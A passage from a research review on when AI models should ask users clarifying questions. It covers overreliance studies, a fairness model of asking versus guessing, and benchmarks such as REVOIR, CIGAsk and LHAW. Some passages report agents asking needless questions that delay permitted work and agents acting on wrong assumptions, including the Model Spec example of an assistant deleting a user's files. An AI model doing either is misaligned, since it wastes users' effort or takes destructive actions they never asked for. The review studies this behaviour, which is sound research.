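However, better fit doesn't easily explain why people were more likely to miss faults in the parts of the plan the assistant had asked about. Participants who answered no questions named 38% of the faults. Those who answered questions named 37% of the faults in the parts the assistant hadn't asked about, but only 23% in the parts it had. Knowing that the assistant has understood who will install the lock is no reason to believe that the lock will arrive on time. People seem to have treated the whole subject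 as settled once they had discussed some of it.

The researchers offer that explanation and another that their design can't rule out. The parts that the questions covered always matched the participant's choice, while the remaining part might not. Participants may have read a paragraph more closely because it went against their taste, and so noticed the fault. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to ask people questions and then ignore their answers, or match their preferences without asking.

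The drop in review time is harder to interpret. Review time also fell for correct plans, from 75.5 to 53.3 seconds, so the drop wasn't only due to people spending longer on faults they had found. But timing started when the plan arrived, and people who had already weighed the options while answering questions had less to take in. They may have done some of the thinking earlier instead of skipping it.

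The experiment also differs from ordinary use in ways that could affect the size of the effect. Two-thirds of the plans were faulty, participants faced no consequences from the plans they accepted, and they hadn't written the requests or chosen the requirements. People might check a requirement more carefully if it were their own. All the faults were broken requirements, which are probably among the easier faults to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error.

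Most importantly, plans in this experiment were equally likely to be faulty whether or not the assistant had asked questions. A real assistant that asks might make fewer mistakes. People accepted 39% of faulty plans without questions and 52% with them. Since 39 is three-quarters of 52, asking would have to prevent a quarter of faulty plans to keep the number of accepted faulty plans from rising. A question about preferences may not do that, because the assistant in this experiment already had the requirements and broke them anyway. A question about hard limits has a better chance, since it can reveal a requirement the assistant didn't know about.

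This is a problem for an adviser that plans to ask a question and then rely on the user to correct any remaining mistakes. Users will make fewer corrections after answering, especially about what they were asked. An applicant who has just discussed their spending with the adviser may be the least likely to notice that the plan is wrong about their spending.

### Asking fewer questions and making them easier

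The obvious way to reduce the burden of questions is to ask fewer of them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained a language model to ask better questions by rewarding it for recovering missing details from simulated users. It then tested the model on 76 people who were using an image generator to recreate a picture. They could answer up to 15 questions and stop at any time. They matched the picture more closely with the trained model than with the untrained one, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time.

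One round of clarification is often enough. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) observed healthcare professionals using an assistant that turns questions about clinical data into database queries. Of 42 exchanges that involved clarification, 36 needed only one round. The assistant asked for clarification after a quarter of the questions that people worded themselves, and after fewer than 2% of those that the system had suggested or the researchers had set.

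Asking users fewer questions reduces the burden on them, but it may not make them check plans more carefully. Participants in *Is That Clear?* answered only two questions before each plan and still accepted more faulty plans.

Giving people options to choose from, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, has similar strengths and limits. Microsoft recommends selectable options, and the low effort ratings in *Is That Clear?* suggest that people find this format easy. The experiment didn't test whether it is easier than open questions. Showing the drawbacks of each option didn't stop people from overlooking faults. As with a menu of plans, people should be able to reject every option and explain why.

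### Letting people skip a question

An assistant can reduce the burden further by making a question optional and stating what it will assume if the user doesn't answer: "Are you short of time? If you skip this, the plan will include overtime." If everyone who is short of time answers and everyone else skips, this burdens users no more than proposing overtime and waiting for objections, because either way only the people who need a different plan have to respond.

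The risk is similar, since anyone who is short of time but misses the question gets a plan that includes overtime. The health study by Sayres and colleagues shows that people can easily overlook questions in a long reply, so the adviser should repeat the assumption in the plan.

None of these experiments tested a skip button with a stated default. Web searchers can already ignore a question and look at the results. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that a speech-only system may not allow this, so it has to decide at each step whether to ask or answer. The two-column design from the health study also makes questions optional, since users can always see the current best answer and stop when it is good enough. But seeing an answer from the start could also encourage people to stop too soon.

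### Checking the plan against what the user said

The assistant can reduce the burden on the user by asking fewer, easier and optional questions. To catch faults that people overlook, *Is That Clear?* suggests that the assistant compare its plan with the user's stated requirements before showing it, and check most thoroughly the parts that its questions touched. The assistant can identify those parts, and the check takes none of the user's time. By the calculation above, a check that removed a quarter of faulty plans would offset the rise in acceptance that the experiment found. The researchers did not test such a check, and a model that missed a requirement while writing a plan may miss it again while checking.

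The assistant could also ask the user to check its plan. The paper cites earlier research in which systems that made people stop and think reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but people liked those systems less. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) randomly assigned people to different ways of agreeing to an app's privacy policy. People were more likely to call the process a burden when it involved more enforced reading and retakes, though the association was modest. Asking the user to check every part of every plan would bring back the burden the assistant was trying to avoid, so it makes sense to reserve checks for requirements where a mistake would be serious.

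The wording of a check probably matters too. A label such as "spending: covered" could reinforce the impression that nothing is left to check, and a general warning that the plan may contain mistakes might not help much. In the experiment, people who later said they had noticed the specific fault accepted the faulty part only 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing. Putting the user's requirement next to the step that might violate it would be more useful: "You said that you can't reduce your spending. This plan needs you to spend $200 less a month. Is that possible?"

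## Who is badly served when the assistant guesses

Everyone who is asked a question has the burden of answering it, but most of the benefit goes to the people the assistant would otherwise have misjudged. In the loan example, asking about time lowers the plan's cost from 3 to 2 for three-quarters of applicants, who would otherwise have received refinancing, and from 10 to 3 for the risk-averse quarter. If the burden of answering is 1.5, the question is still worth asking on average, but the first group would have been slightly better off without it.

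*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a small mathematical model of this trade-off to show when an assistant that aims for the best average result will decide not to ask, and who is worse off as a result.

### Two kinds of traveller

Suppose an assistant is planning a trip for a traveller with $n$ yes-or-no preferences, such as whether they want the expensive version of each activity. A share $\alpha$ of travellers belong to a cluster that starts out wanting the expensive version every time, and the rest belong to one that starts out wanting the cheap version. Each preference then flips with probability $p$, the noise rate, so a thrifty traveller may still want one expensive dinner.

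The assistant knows $\alpha$ and $p$ but not which cluster the traveller belongs to, and it can't ask directly, perhaps because people don't want to reveal their finances. It asks about $k$ of the preferences and guesses the others. If it gets $B$ of them wrong, the traveller's utility is

$$U = n - k - B,$$

so answering a question is as bad for the traveller as one wrong guess. To get the highest average utility, the assistant works out which cluster is more likely and fills in all the remaining preferences with that cluster's usual choice.

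In an example with ten preferences, a noise rate of 0.1, and 90% of travellers in the cluster with expensive tastes, an assistant that asks nothing books the expensive version of everything. On average, travellers in the majority agree with nine of the ten bookings and get a utility of 9, while those in the minority agree with one and get a utility of 1. The average utility across all travellers is $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 8.2$.

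Now suppose it asks about one activity. Nine in ten minority travellers will answer "cheap", and so will one in ten majority travellers. Since the majority is nine times as large, a traveller who answers "cheap" is equally likely to come from either cluster. If the assistant resolves this tie in favour of the minority, it identifies the right cluster for 90% of the people in each. Those travellers get $10 - 1 - 0.9 = 8.1$ on average and the others get 0.9, so both clusters average

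$$0.9 \times 8.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 7.38.$$

Guessing therefore gives the higher average, while asking is better for the worse-off cluster. If the assistant broke the tie in favour of the majority, the overall average would still be 7.38, but minority travellers would get only 0.9. An assistant that considered only the average would have no reason to prefer one way of using the answer over the other.

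Whether a question raises the average depends on the size of the minority. If the clusters were equally large, guessing would give an average of 5 and one question would raise it to 7.38. A minority traveller gains 6.38 from the question in both cases, but when there are few such travellers, their gains don't make up for everyone else's losses. At this noise rate, one question raises the average only if the minority is larger than about 20%. Even with no noise, when a single answer reveals the cluster, the question lowers everyone's score by 1 and saves each minority traveller $n$ wrong guesses, so with a 10% minority, asking raises the average only if more than ten preferences are at stake. Park and colleagues likewise find that with a 90% majority and only three or six preferences, asking doesn't raise the average at any noise rate.

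The table compares these policies with two others. In one, the assistant asks two questions and treats the traveller as thrifty only if both answers are "cheap". In the other, it asks nothing and books five expensive activities and five cheap ones.

| Policy | Majority average | Minority average | Overall average | Travellers placed in the wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the majority's tastes | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 10% |
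| Ask one question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 | 10% |
| Ask two questions | 7.14 | 5.98 | 7.02 | 2.8% |
| Ask nothing and book half of each | 5 | 5 | 5 | None |

Asking one question makes the clusters equally likely to get a bad trip, but it doesn't reduce the number of travellers who get one. Instead of the whole minority, a tenth of each cluster now gets a bad trip, because those travellers happened to give an answer untypical of their cluster. This is an improvement only if it is worse for the same people to lose every time than for the losses to fall at random.

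### Giving more weight to people who do badly

To represent concern about inequality, Park and colleagues use a standard family of welfare functions from economics:

$$W(k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{users}} U^{\,1-\gamma}\Big].$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, this is the ordinary total. As $\gamma$ rises, low utilities count for more, and in the limit only the worst outcome matters. The formula uses what each person actually gets, not the cluster's average, so sharing the bad trips more evenly does not raise its value.

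The trip example shows roughly how $\gamma$ changes the best policy, if we assume that each traveller gets the average for their position. At $\gamma = 2$, the best policy is the one with the lowest average of $1/U$. That average is 0.20 for guessing, 0.22 for one question, 0.17 for two questions and 0.20 for booking half of each, so the assistant should ask two questions. At $\gamma = 10$, almost all the weight falls on the lowest utility. Two questions still leave 2.8% of travellers with a utility of about 0.8, whereas booking half of each gives everyone about 5, so the assistant should go back to asking nothing and book half of each.

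Park and colleagues find the same rise and fall in the full model. With 25 preferences, equal clusters and a noise rate of 0.1, the best number of questions is four at $\gamma = 2$, six at $\gamma = 5$ and two at $\gamma = 10$. The best number falls at the highest $\gamma$ because questions can't improve the worst possible outcome. If every guess is wrong, the traveller's utility is $n - k - (n - k) = 0$, however many questions the assistant has asked. Asking about everything would treat all travellers equally, but each would have a utility of 0.

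The best way to use the answers also changes. An assistant that maximises only the average plans entirely for the more likely cluster, while one that is averse to inequality hedges. Suppose the clusters are equal, and a traveller with ten preferences answers "cheap" to both of the assistant's questions. To maximise the average, the assistant should book the cheap version of all eight remaining activities. To protect the worst-off as strictly as possible, it should book five cheap and three expensive, because that minimises the chance of getting everything wrong. This second plan resembles the minimax-regret plan for the loan applicant, except that it uses the probabilities.

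Park and colleagues prove that an assistant in their model can't raise welfare by adding randomness to its guesses. Sometimes booking the cheap trip would give minority travellers a chance, but somebody would still end up with each bad trip. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study algorithms that draw up a shortlist for people to choose from. They find that in some cases, only an algorithm with some randomness leaves every type of user better off than they would have been alone. The results are compatible because Song and colleagues measure each type of user's expected result, which a lottery can improve.

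Fairer treatment doesn't always produce more varied guesses either. In the trip model, an assistant that maximises the average fills in the remaining preferences in only two ways, one for each cluster, so some concern for inequality tends to add variety. In the example with 25 preferences, the entropy of the assistant's guesses, a measure of how varied they are, rises from 1.23 to 2.42 as $\gamma$ goes from 2 to 5, then falls to 1.50 at $\gamma = 10$. With only two questions, a traveller can say "cheap" zero, one or two times, so the assistant faces at most three situations.

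### A test on sushi rankings

Real preferences don't fall into two neat clusters, so Park and colleagues also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A decision tree picked the most informative kinds to ask about, and the assistant filled in the most likely answer for the rest.

With no concern for inequality, asking became worthwhile only at three questions, and the best number was four. With greater concern for inequality, the best number rose to nine at $\gamma = 5$ and to all ten at $\gamma = 10$. This is the opposite of the theoretical result, in which extreme concern for the worst-off makes questions useless.

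The difference comes from the price of a question, which was 1 in the theory and 0.3 in the test. If a question costs $c$ and every guess is wrong, the user's utility is

$$n - ck - (n - k) = (1 - c)\,k.$$

If answering a question lowers a user's utility by 1, the worst possible outcome is always 0, however many questions the assistant asks. If it lowers utility by 0.3, each question raises the worst possible outcome by 0.7, and asking all ten guarantees everyone a utility of 7. So whether a fair assistant should ask many questions or none depends on whether answering is less of a burden than living with a wrong guess.

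The exact numbers are less reliable. Everyone liked exactly two kinds, so the tenth answer can be worked out from the first nine, and the last question should only add to the burden. An assistant could also have asked nothing and marked all ten kinds as not liked. It would have made two mistakes with each person and left everyone at 8, which is better than 7. The test is good evidence that the best number of questions depends on how much one cares about inequality, but weak evidence that a fair assistant should ask about everything.

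When questions burden users less, there is also less conflict between maximizing average utility and serving the minority. In the trip example, if each question reduces utility by 0.3, the average is 8.20 with no questions, 8.08 with one and 8.42 with two. Asking two questions is now best on average, and it raises the minority's utility from 1 to 7.38. An assistant that looked only one question ahead would miss this, because asking just one question lowers the average.

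### People with the least to spare

The trip model assumes that questions burden everyone equally, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) discuss a worry about advice in general that makes this assumption look important. Disadvantaged people probably need to reverse decisions most often, but they may have the least time, energy and money, and the fewest social connections, to help them do it. The paper cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 46% of American adults couldn't have covered a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. A plan that inconveniences one applicant may be impossible for another with the same record at the bank.

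An assistant can ask people about their circumstances, but answering also takes time and energy. Suppose the question about time is a burden of 2 for loan applicants who are short of time and 0.5 for everyone else. The average burden is 1.1, well below the question's value of 2.50, so the adviser asks. Applicants who are short of time then get a plan that is better for them than refinancing by 1, but answering was a burden of 2, so the question about their lack of time leaves them, and only them, worse off.

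Nobody seems to have measured how much more burdensome questions are for people in this position. The closest evidence is indirect. *Accessible, but Not Adopted* (2026) reports that low-income students who were the first in their families to attend college often had no time to learn AI tools, because paid work and their studies came first. One said, "I don't have time to think about AI".

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise the worry against their own proposals and reply that recourse already exists and is unequal. Wealthy people pay lawyers to get parking tickets cancelled, and well-connected people call in favours. Improving the advice that everyone else receives doesn't stop anyone from also tackling the insecurity that makes people need it. This is a good reply to someone who would abolish recourse advice, but it doesn't help an adviser decide how many questions to ask.

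Some of the paper's other suggestions are more useful for that. A relative or other representative could act for someone who can't, such as a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer has refused to pay. The representative could presumably answer the questions too, though they would be guessing about some of what the patient would find hard. The paper also proposes a limit on how burdensome a recommended plan can be. Above that limit, the system would still show the easiest plan but warn that it is probably too much to ask, since recommending it would imply that people who don't follow it have only themselves to blame. A limit based on what most people find hard wouldn't help the applicant with the medical bills, however, because cutting spending looks easy for most people.

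Audits can have the same blind spot. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) compares social groups by the average effort needed to make the easiest change that would reverse a decision. Its method can weight changes differently, but its tests gave every change the same weight for every person. An audit run this way would find equal effort for two groups with identical records even if one had far less time and money to spare. Budde and colleagues' simulations showed the same problem with hard limits.

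Advice from language models may also be worse for people in difficult circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old models, general questions about health and money. Another language model rated the safety of the answers on a seven-point scale. When the rater had no information about the user, the answers scored about 5. When it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness and isolation together, the same answers scored about 3. Answers for the least vulnerable users scored 5 or 6.

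The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to each question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still a point below the score from a rater who knew nothing about them. The facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would mention produced no significant difference in scores, because the two lists were nearly the same. Waiting for people to volunteer their circumstances therefore helps only partly. The researchers didn't check the ratings against human experts, and a rater might score almost any advice lower for someone in serious trouble. The improvement still suggests that missing information caused part of the gap.

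### Average benefit or protection for atypical users

Assistants that ask questions usually aim for the best average result across users. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that an answer written for the average user fails people who differ from the average. Their system learns which preferences tend to go together, so five questions can reveal much of what a user wants. This helps atypical users whose preferences follow a known pattern. But the system still maximises average fit, and the researchers left out preferences held by fewer than three users, so the study provides little evidence about the most unusual people.

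*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defends total benefit as a central aim for AI systems in general, and measures it as a weighted sum of what each person gets. In the trip example, asking one question lowers the benefit to each of nine travellers by 1.62 and raises the tenth's by 6.38, so the losses add up to more than twice the gain. Most people are also unusual in some ways and ordinary in others. If each traveller had a one-in-ten chance of being in the minority on any given trip, everyone would average 8.2 over the years with guessing and 7.38 with asking, so they should all prefer the assistant to guess.

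That argument fails if the same people are in the minority every time, and some evidence suggests they may be. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared the default judgements of open-weight language models with those of human annotators from different groups. The models agreed most with White and college-educated annotators, although they matched men and women equally well. The tasks involved rating and labelling, not estimating what users find costly. Still, a model with a consistent default will tend to misjudge the same people from one task to the next, and its default may not match what most of its users want.

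Philosophers have approached the disagreement by asking which rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the total, and John Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that such reasoning might require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five online studies with 2,508 people. Participants played a tree-harvesting game in which some players started with much better fields. They chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those already ahead. In four of the five studies, people who chose without knowing their own position were more likely to favour the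 disadvantaged. The effect wasn't significant in the fifth, where the options were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B".

Many also stood by their choice. In one of the studies, with 890 people, researchers took some players who had chosen the rule that helps the disadvantaged and moved them into positions where it no longer benefited them. Of those who had first chosen without knowing their position, 66% chose the rule again, compared with 30% of those who had known. These results support Rawls's prediction better than Harsanyi's, but they concern people who start with less. Someone with unusual taste in sushi isn't disadvantaged in that sense, and few people would think everyone else should answer nine questions for that person's sake.

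Protecting the people who do worst is also different from making everyone equal. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) compares a system that gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8 with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A rule that only minimises inequality would select the first, although the second is better for four people and only 0.02 worse for the fifth. The difference is clearer in the trip example, where booking half of each treats the clusters equally, at 5 each, but both do better on average when the assistant asks two questions.

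Song and colleagues offer a third standard, *uplift*, which requires every type of user to do better with the assistant than without it. This is a modest standard. A traveller who planned the trip alone would have to settle all ten preferences, and if each decision were as burdensome as answering a question, their utility would be 0. Guessing gives minority travellers a utility of 1, so it meets the standard for them. It may not for the refused loan applicant, who could spend months trying to cut medical bills and end up worse off than with no advice.

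Helping the worst-served groups doesn't always lower average quality. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) describes a way to choose a language model's standing instructions so that the worst-served groups get better answers, while limiting any loss in average quality. In a test with questions about consumer finance, it reduced shortcomings in the answers by about 13% both on average and for the worst-served groups. The baseline was no adjustment, so choosing instructions purely for average quality might have improved the average as much or more.

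Much of the remaining conflict depends on how harm is measured. Park and colleagues' formula counts every wrong guess as 1, but a traveller on a tight budget who gets an expensive itinerary probably loses more than a wealthy one who gets a cheap hotel. If wrong guesses hurt minority travellers just over twice as much as they hurt the majority, asking one question also gives the better average. An assistant that maximises average benefit should therefore ask more often when the people it is likely to misjudge are those a mistake would hurt most.

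## Whether assistants can tell when a question is worth asking

An assistant can follow that advice only if it can judge, for each request, how likely it is to be wrong about the user, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether an answer would change the plan. Many researchers prefer deciding case by case to following a fixed policy. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) cites Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. It draws from that paper the principle that software should weigh the benefit of asking against the disruption of interrupting.

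The formula for the value of information can be used to decide whether a question is worth asking. Using it requires a list of things the user might want, a probability for each, and a prediction of how the user would answer. Language models can produce rough versions of all three, but it is not yet clear whether they are good enough.

### Simulating the conversation first

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR (September 2026), a system that makes a language model do this calculation before it replies, without any training. The model first writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. For the refused loan applicant, the guesses might be that they are short of time, on a tight budget or worried about interest rates.

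The model then drafts some questions. To value one, it picks a guess, plays a user who fits it, and writes that user's answer. It rescores its guesses in light of the answer, drafts a plan, and grades the plan against them. The average grade over many such rehearsals, minus the burden of reading and answering, is the value of asking. The model values a plan in much the same way, except that the simulated user either accepts the plan or corrects it. In symbols,

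$$V_{\text{act}} = R + F - c_{\text{correction}}, \qquad V_{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\,[V_{\text{act}} \text{ after the answer}] - c_{\text{question}} - c_{\text{answer}}.$$

Here $R$ is the expected benefit of proposing the plan now, allowing for the chance that the user rejects it. $F$ is the expected benefit of the revised plan after a correction, and each $c$ is a burden on the user. The assistant asks only if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is larger than $V_{\text{act}}$. If the first plan is final, $F$ and the burden of correction drop out of the comparison, which makes asking more attractive. In the loan example, the same comparison favoured proposing overtime.

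Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried this on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences. One user might want non-dairy milk, and another might want drinks served first. With examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users who appeared in the examples and 56.0% for new users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

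The difference in the number of questions slightly overstates REVOIR's advantage, because nobody had designed the rival methods to ask fewer questions. But REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started the task, while its rivals could ask along the way. With examples, REVOIR also scored about six points higher than the assistant that always asked. That assistant had heard far more answers, so part of the gain probably came from the examples and from using answers better, not from choosing when to ask. More than four in ten preferences still went unmet.

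The researchers also tested the methods on ambiguous factual questions. In one version the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other the simulated user could correct it. When corrections were available, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose with every other method. REVOIR asked less because it determined that a question often gained nothing over answering and letting the user correct the answer.

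Ordinary reasoning models did not work out on their own when a question was worth asking. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 mini at five levels of reasoning effort and let it choose between asking and answering. Above the "low" setting it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra effort to improve their answer to the question as they had understood it. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports a similar result for programming, where reasoning models wrote better code from complete requirements but were not much better at asking about incomplete ones. So we shouldn't expect models to get better at judging when to ask just by thinking for longer.

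REVOIR has a weakness that more computation won't fix. In the question-answering experiments, one language model guessed the user's intentions, simulated the user, wrote the answers and graded them. If the model's guesses don't include an applicant with medical bills, it won't simulate one, so it will assign no value to a question that would reveal the bills.

### Training a model to ask

REVOIR repeats its rehearsals for every decision. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) instead trained a model to ask well without them. They tested their method, CIGAsk, mainly on questions about company accounts. In a typical query, the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The researchers trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, and had an older model, GPT-4o, play a user who knew which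 year was meant.

Besides rewarding correct answers, CIGAsk uses two further signals. One rewards useful questions. If $y^*$ is the correct answer, the reward for a question is proportional to

$$\log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the user's reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{same conversation without it}),$$

where a frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities. A reply that makes the correct answer look more likely earns the question a higher reward. The copy has to be frozen because otherwise the scoring would shift as the model learned. When the researchers let the model in training score its own questions, it ended up asking about only 23% of ambiguous queries.

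The other signal concerns when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query, and gets nothing for answering one directly. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a query being ambiguous, its expected score is $0.6p - 0.3$ for asking and $-0.3p$ for not asking. Ignoring any effect that asking has on the answer, it should ask when $p$ exceeds one third. This threshold doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be.

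| Version | Asks when query is ambiguous | Asks when query is clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask every time | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompted to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.48 |
| Trained with neither signal | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| Trained with the reward for useful questions only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.74 |
| Trained with the signal on when to ask only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.74 |
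| CIGAsk (both) | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.80 |

The untrained model asked more often about clear queries than about ambiguous ones, so prompting alone did not give it useful judgement about when to ask. Its questions were also poor. When asked about the carryforward, it replied, "Could you provide more context?", received a rewording of the query, and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant. But much of the improvement in answers came from training that produced hardly any questions, since the version with neither signal already scored 0.68.

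CIGAsk missed only about one in eight ambiguous queries, but it also asked needless questions about 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 queries, it would ask about some 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About six in ten of its questions would therefore be needless. *CLEAT* (2026), a newer training method, asks about 85.6% of vague instructions in a different test, and makes the right decision in 84% of cases when the test also includes complete instructions.

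It would be hard to train a loan adviser this way. CIGAsk needs a correct answer for every query and a label for whether the query is ambiguous. For loans, that would require records of which plan each applicant would have found easiest, and nobody has collected them. Ambiguity also depends on the applicant's circumstances, so the same request from the same applicant may call for a question when overtime is available but not when it isn't.

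### Missed questions and needless ones

A wrong assumption does more damage in a task that takes dozens or hundreds of steps. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such tasks in office work, software repair and online tool use. They removed one or two details from complete instructions, such as which file to use or what counts as a top customer, then ran agents on the shortened versions to see whether the missing details mattered. Every attempt failed on some tasks, results varied on others, and on the rest the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. The resulting benchmark has 285 tasks, each with evidence on whether the agent needed to ask a question.

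The table shows the results for the online-tool tasks. "Success" means that at least one of three attempts worked. For the last two columns, a language model reviewed the attempts in which the agent asked something and judged whether the agent had asked needlessly or missed a question it should have asked.

| Model | Attempts with a question | Success, unable to ask | Success, able to ask | Needless questions | Missed questions |
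|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 8% | 31% |

All these models are now old. Those that asked more often missed fewer questions but asked more needless ones, so most of the difference between them seems to reflect how readily they asked rather than how well they judged when to ask. Claude Opus 4.5 is a partial exception, since it asked as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and missed as many questions, but asked fewer needless ones. The last column also understates the problem for models that asked less often, because it leaves out attempts in which the agent never asked anything.

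How often models asked also varied with the kind of work, so a model that asks well in one setting may not ask in another. On software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%.

In one experiment, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Being able to ask improved progress on the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive, so the model kept about two-thirds of the benefit with less than half the questions. When it cut back, it asked least where agents could fill in the missing information themselves. A model can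 evidently adjust its questions when told that the user is busy, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could have guessed this.

### Current models

The newest tests suggest that judgement has improved, at least in the best models. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models customer-service and shopping tasks in which a simulated user revealed preferences only when asked. They charged for attention as follows:

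$$A = \sum_q \,[\,1 + e(q) + w(q)\,],$$

where $e(q)$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for questions that are hard to read. The second surcharge, $w(q)$, is also between 0 and 1. It is high when the user has already given the answer, when the agent could look it up, or when the task doesn't need it.

GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than seven points of task success for each unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. This record, achieved by asking less, is much better than that of the earlier models in LHAW.

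Human judgements give the measure of attention some support. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. Whether the questions were worth asking predicted their judgements nearly as well on its own, while the number of words in the questions predicted them little better than chance. However, the annotators only read transcripts and did not answer the questions themselves.

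Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%. A strict limit of one to three questions per task reduced it by 36% to 73%, but kept only 49% to 80% of the benefit of asking. The best limit was two or three questions for the models that asked well and one for most of the others.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule based on the value of information. It did not reduce the burden on users, and it reduced what models gained from each unit of attention. Their rule estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, while REVOIR estimates how much the answer would improve the result, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had compared the two ideas directly and found that rules that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers about as accurate as REVOIR's, but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with GPT-5.4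 mini.

Even agents that ask good questions miss many requirements. In the shopping tasks, the simulated customer held back about seven requirements on average, and agents with no limit on questions uncovered only 31% of them. Question quality also looks worse in *PersonaCUABench*, where only 24% of the 609 questions that nine recent models asked concerned a requirement the user had left out.

Forcing the agent to ask didn't help there. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to put at least one question to the user before acting, the share of each task it completed fell from 0.434 to 0.421. When the original request was already complete, forced questions lowered completion of tasks such as booking and ordering from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user answered with new constraints that weren't part of the task. In most cases where agents lost points, the user had stated the requirement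 and the agent had tried to meet it and failed, so a better question wouldn't have helped.

Whether current models ask too much or too little depends on the test. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from not acting when it already had enough information. In open conversation, models seem more likely to ask too little. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators wanted to ask a question about almost all of 100 deliberately vague queries, while an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, asked about 2% by default. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that the rate of asking also varies with the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, so a developer can't assume that a model's judgement measured in one product will carry over to another.

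### What developers tell assistants to do

Developers' published instructions mostly leave the model to decide when to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the corresponding rule as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", and notes that it is only a guideline. The rule combines asking with the policy of proposing a plan and stating its assumptions alongside it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the *Model Spec* and mention no change to this rule.

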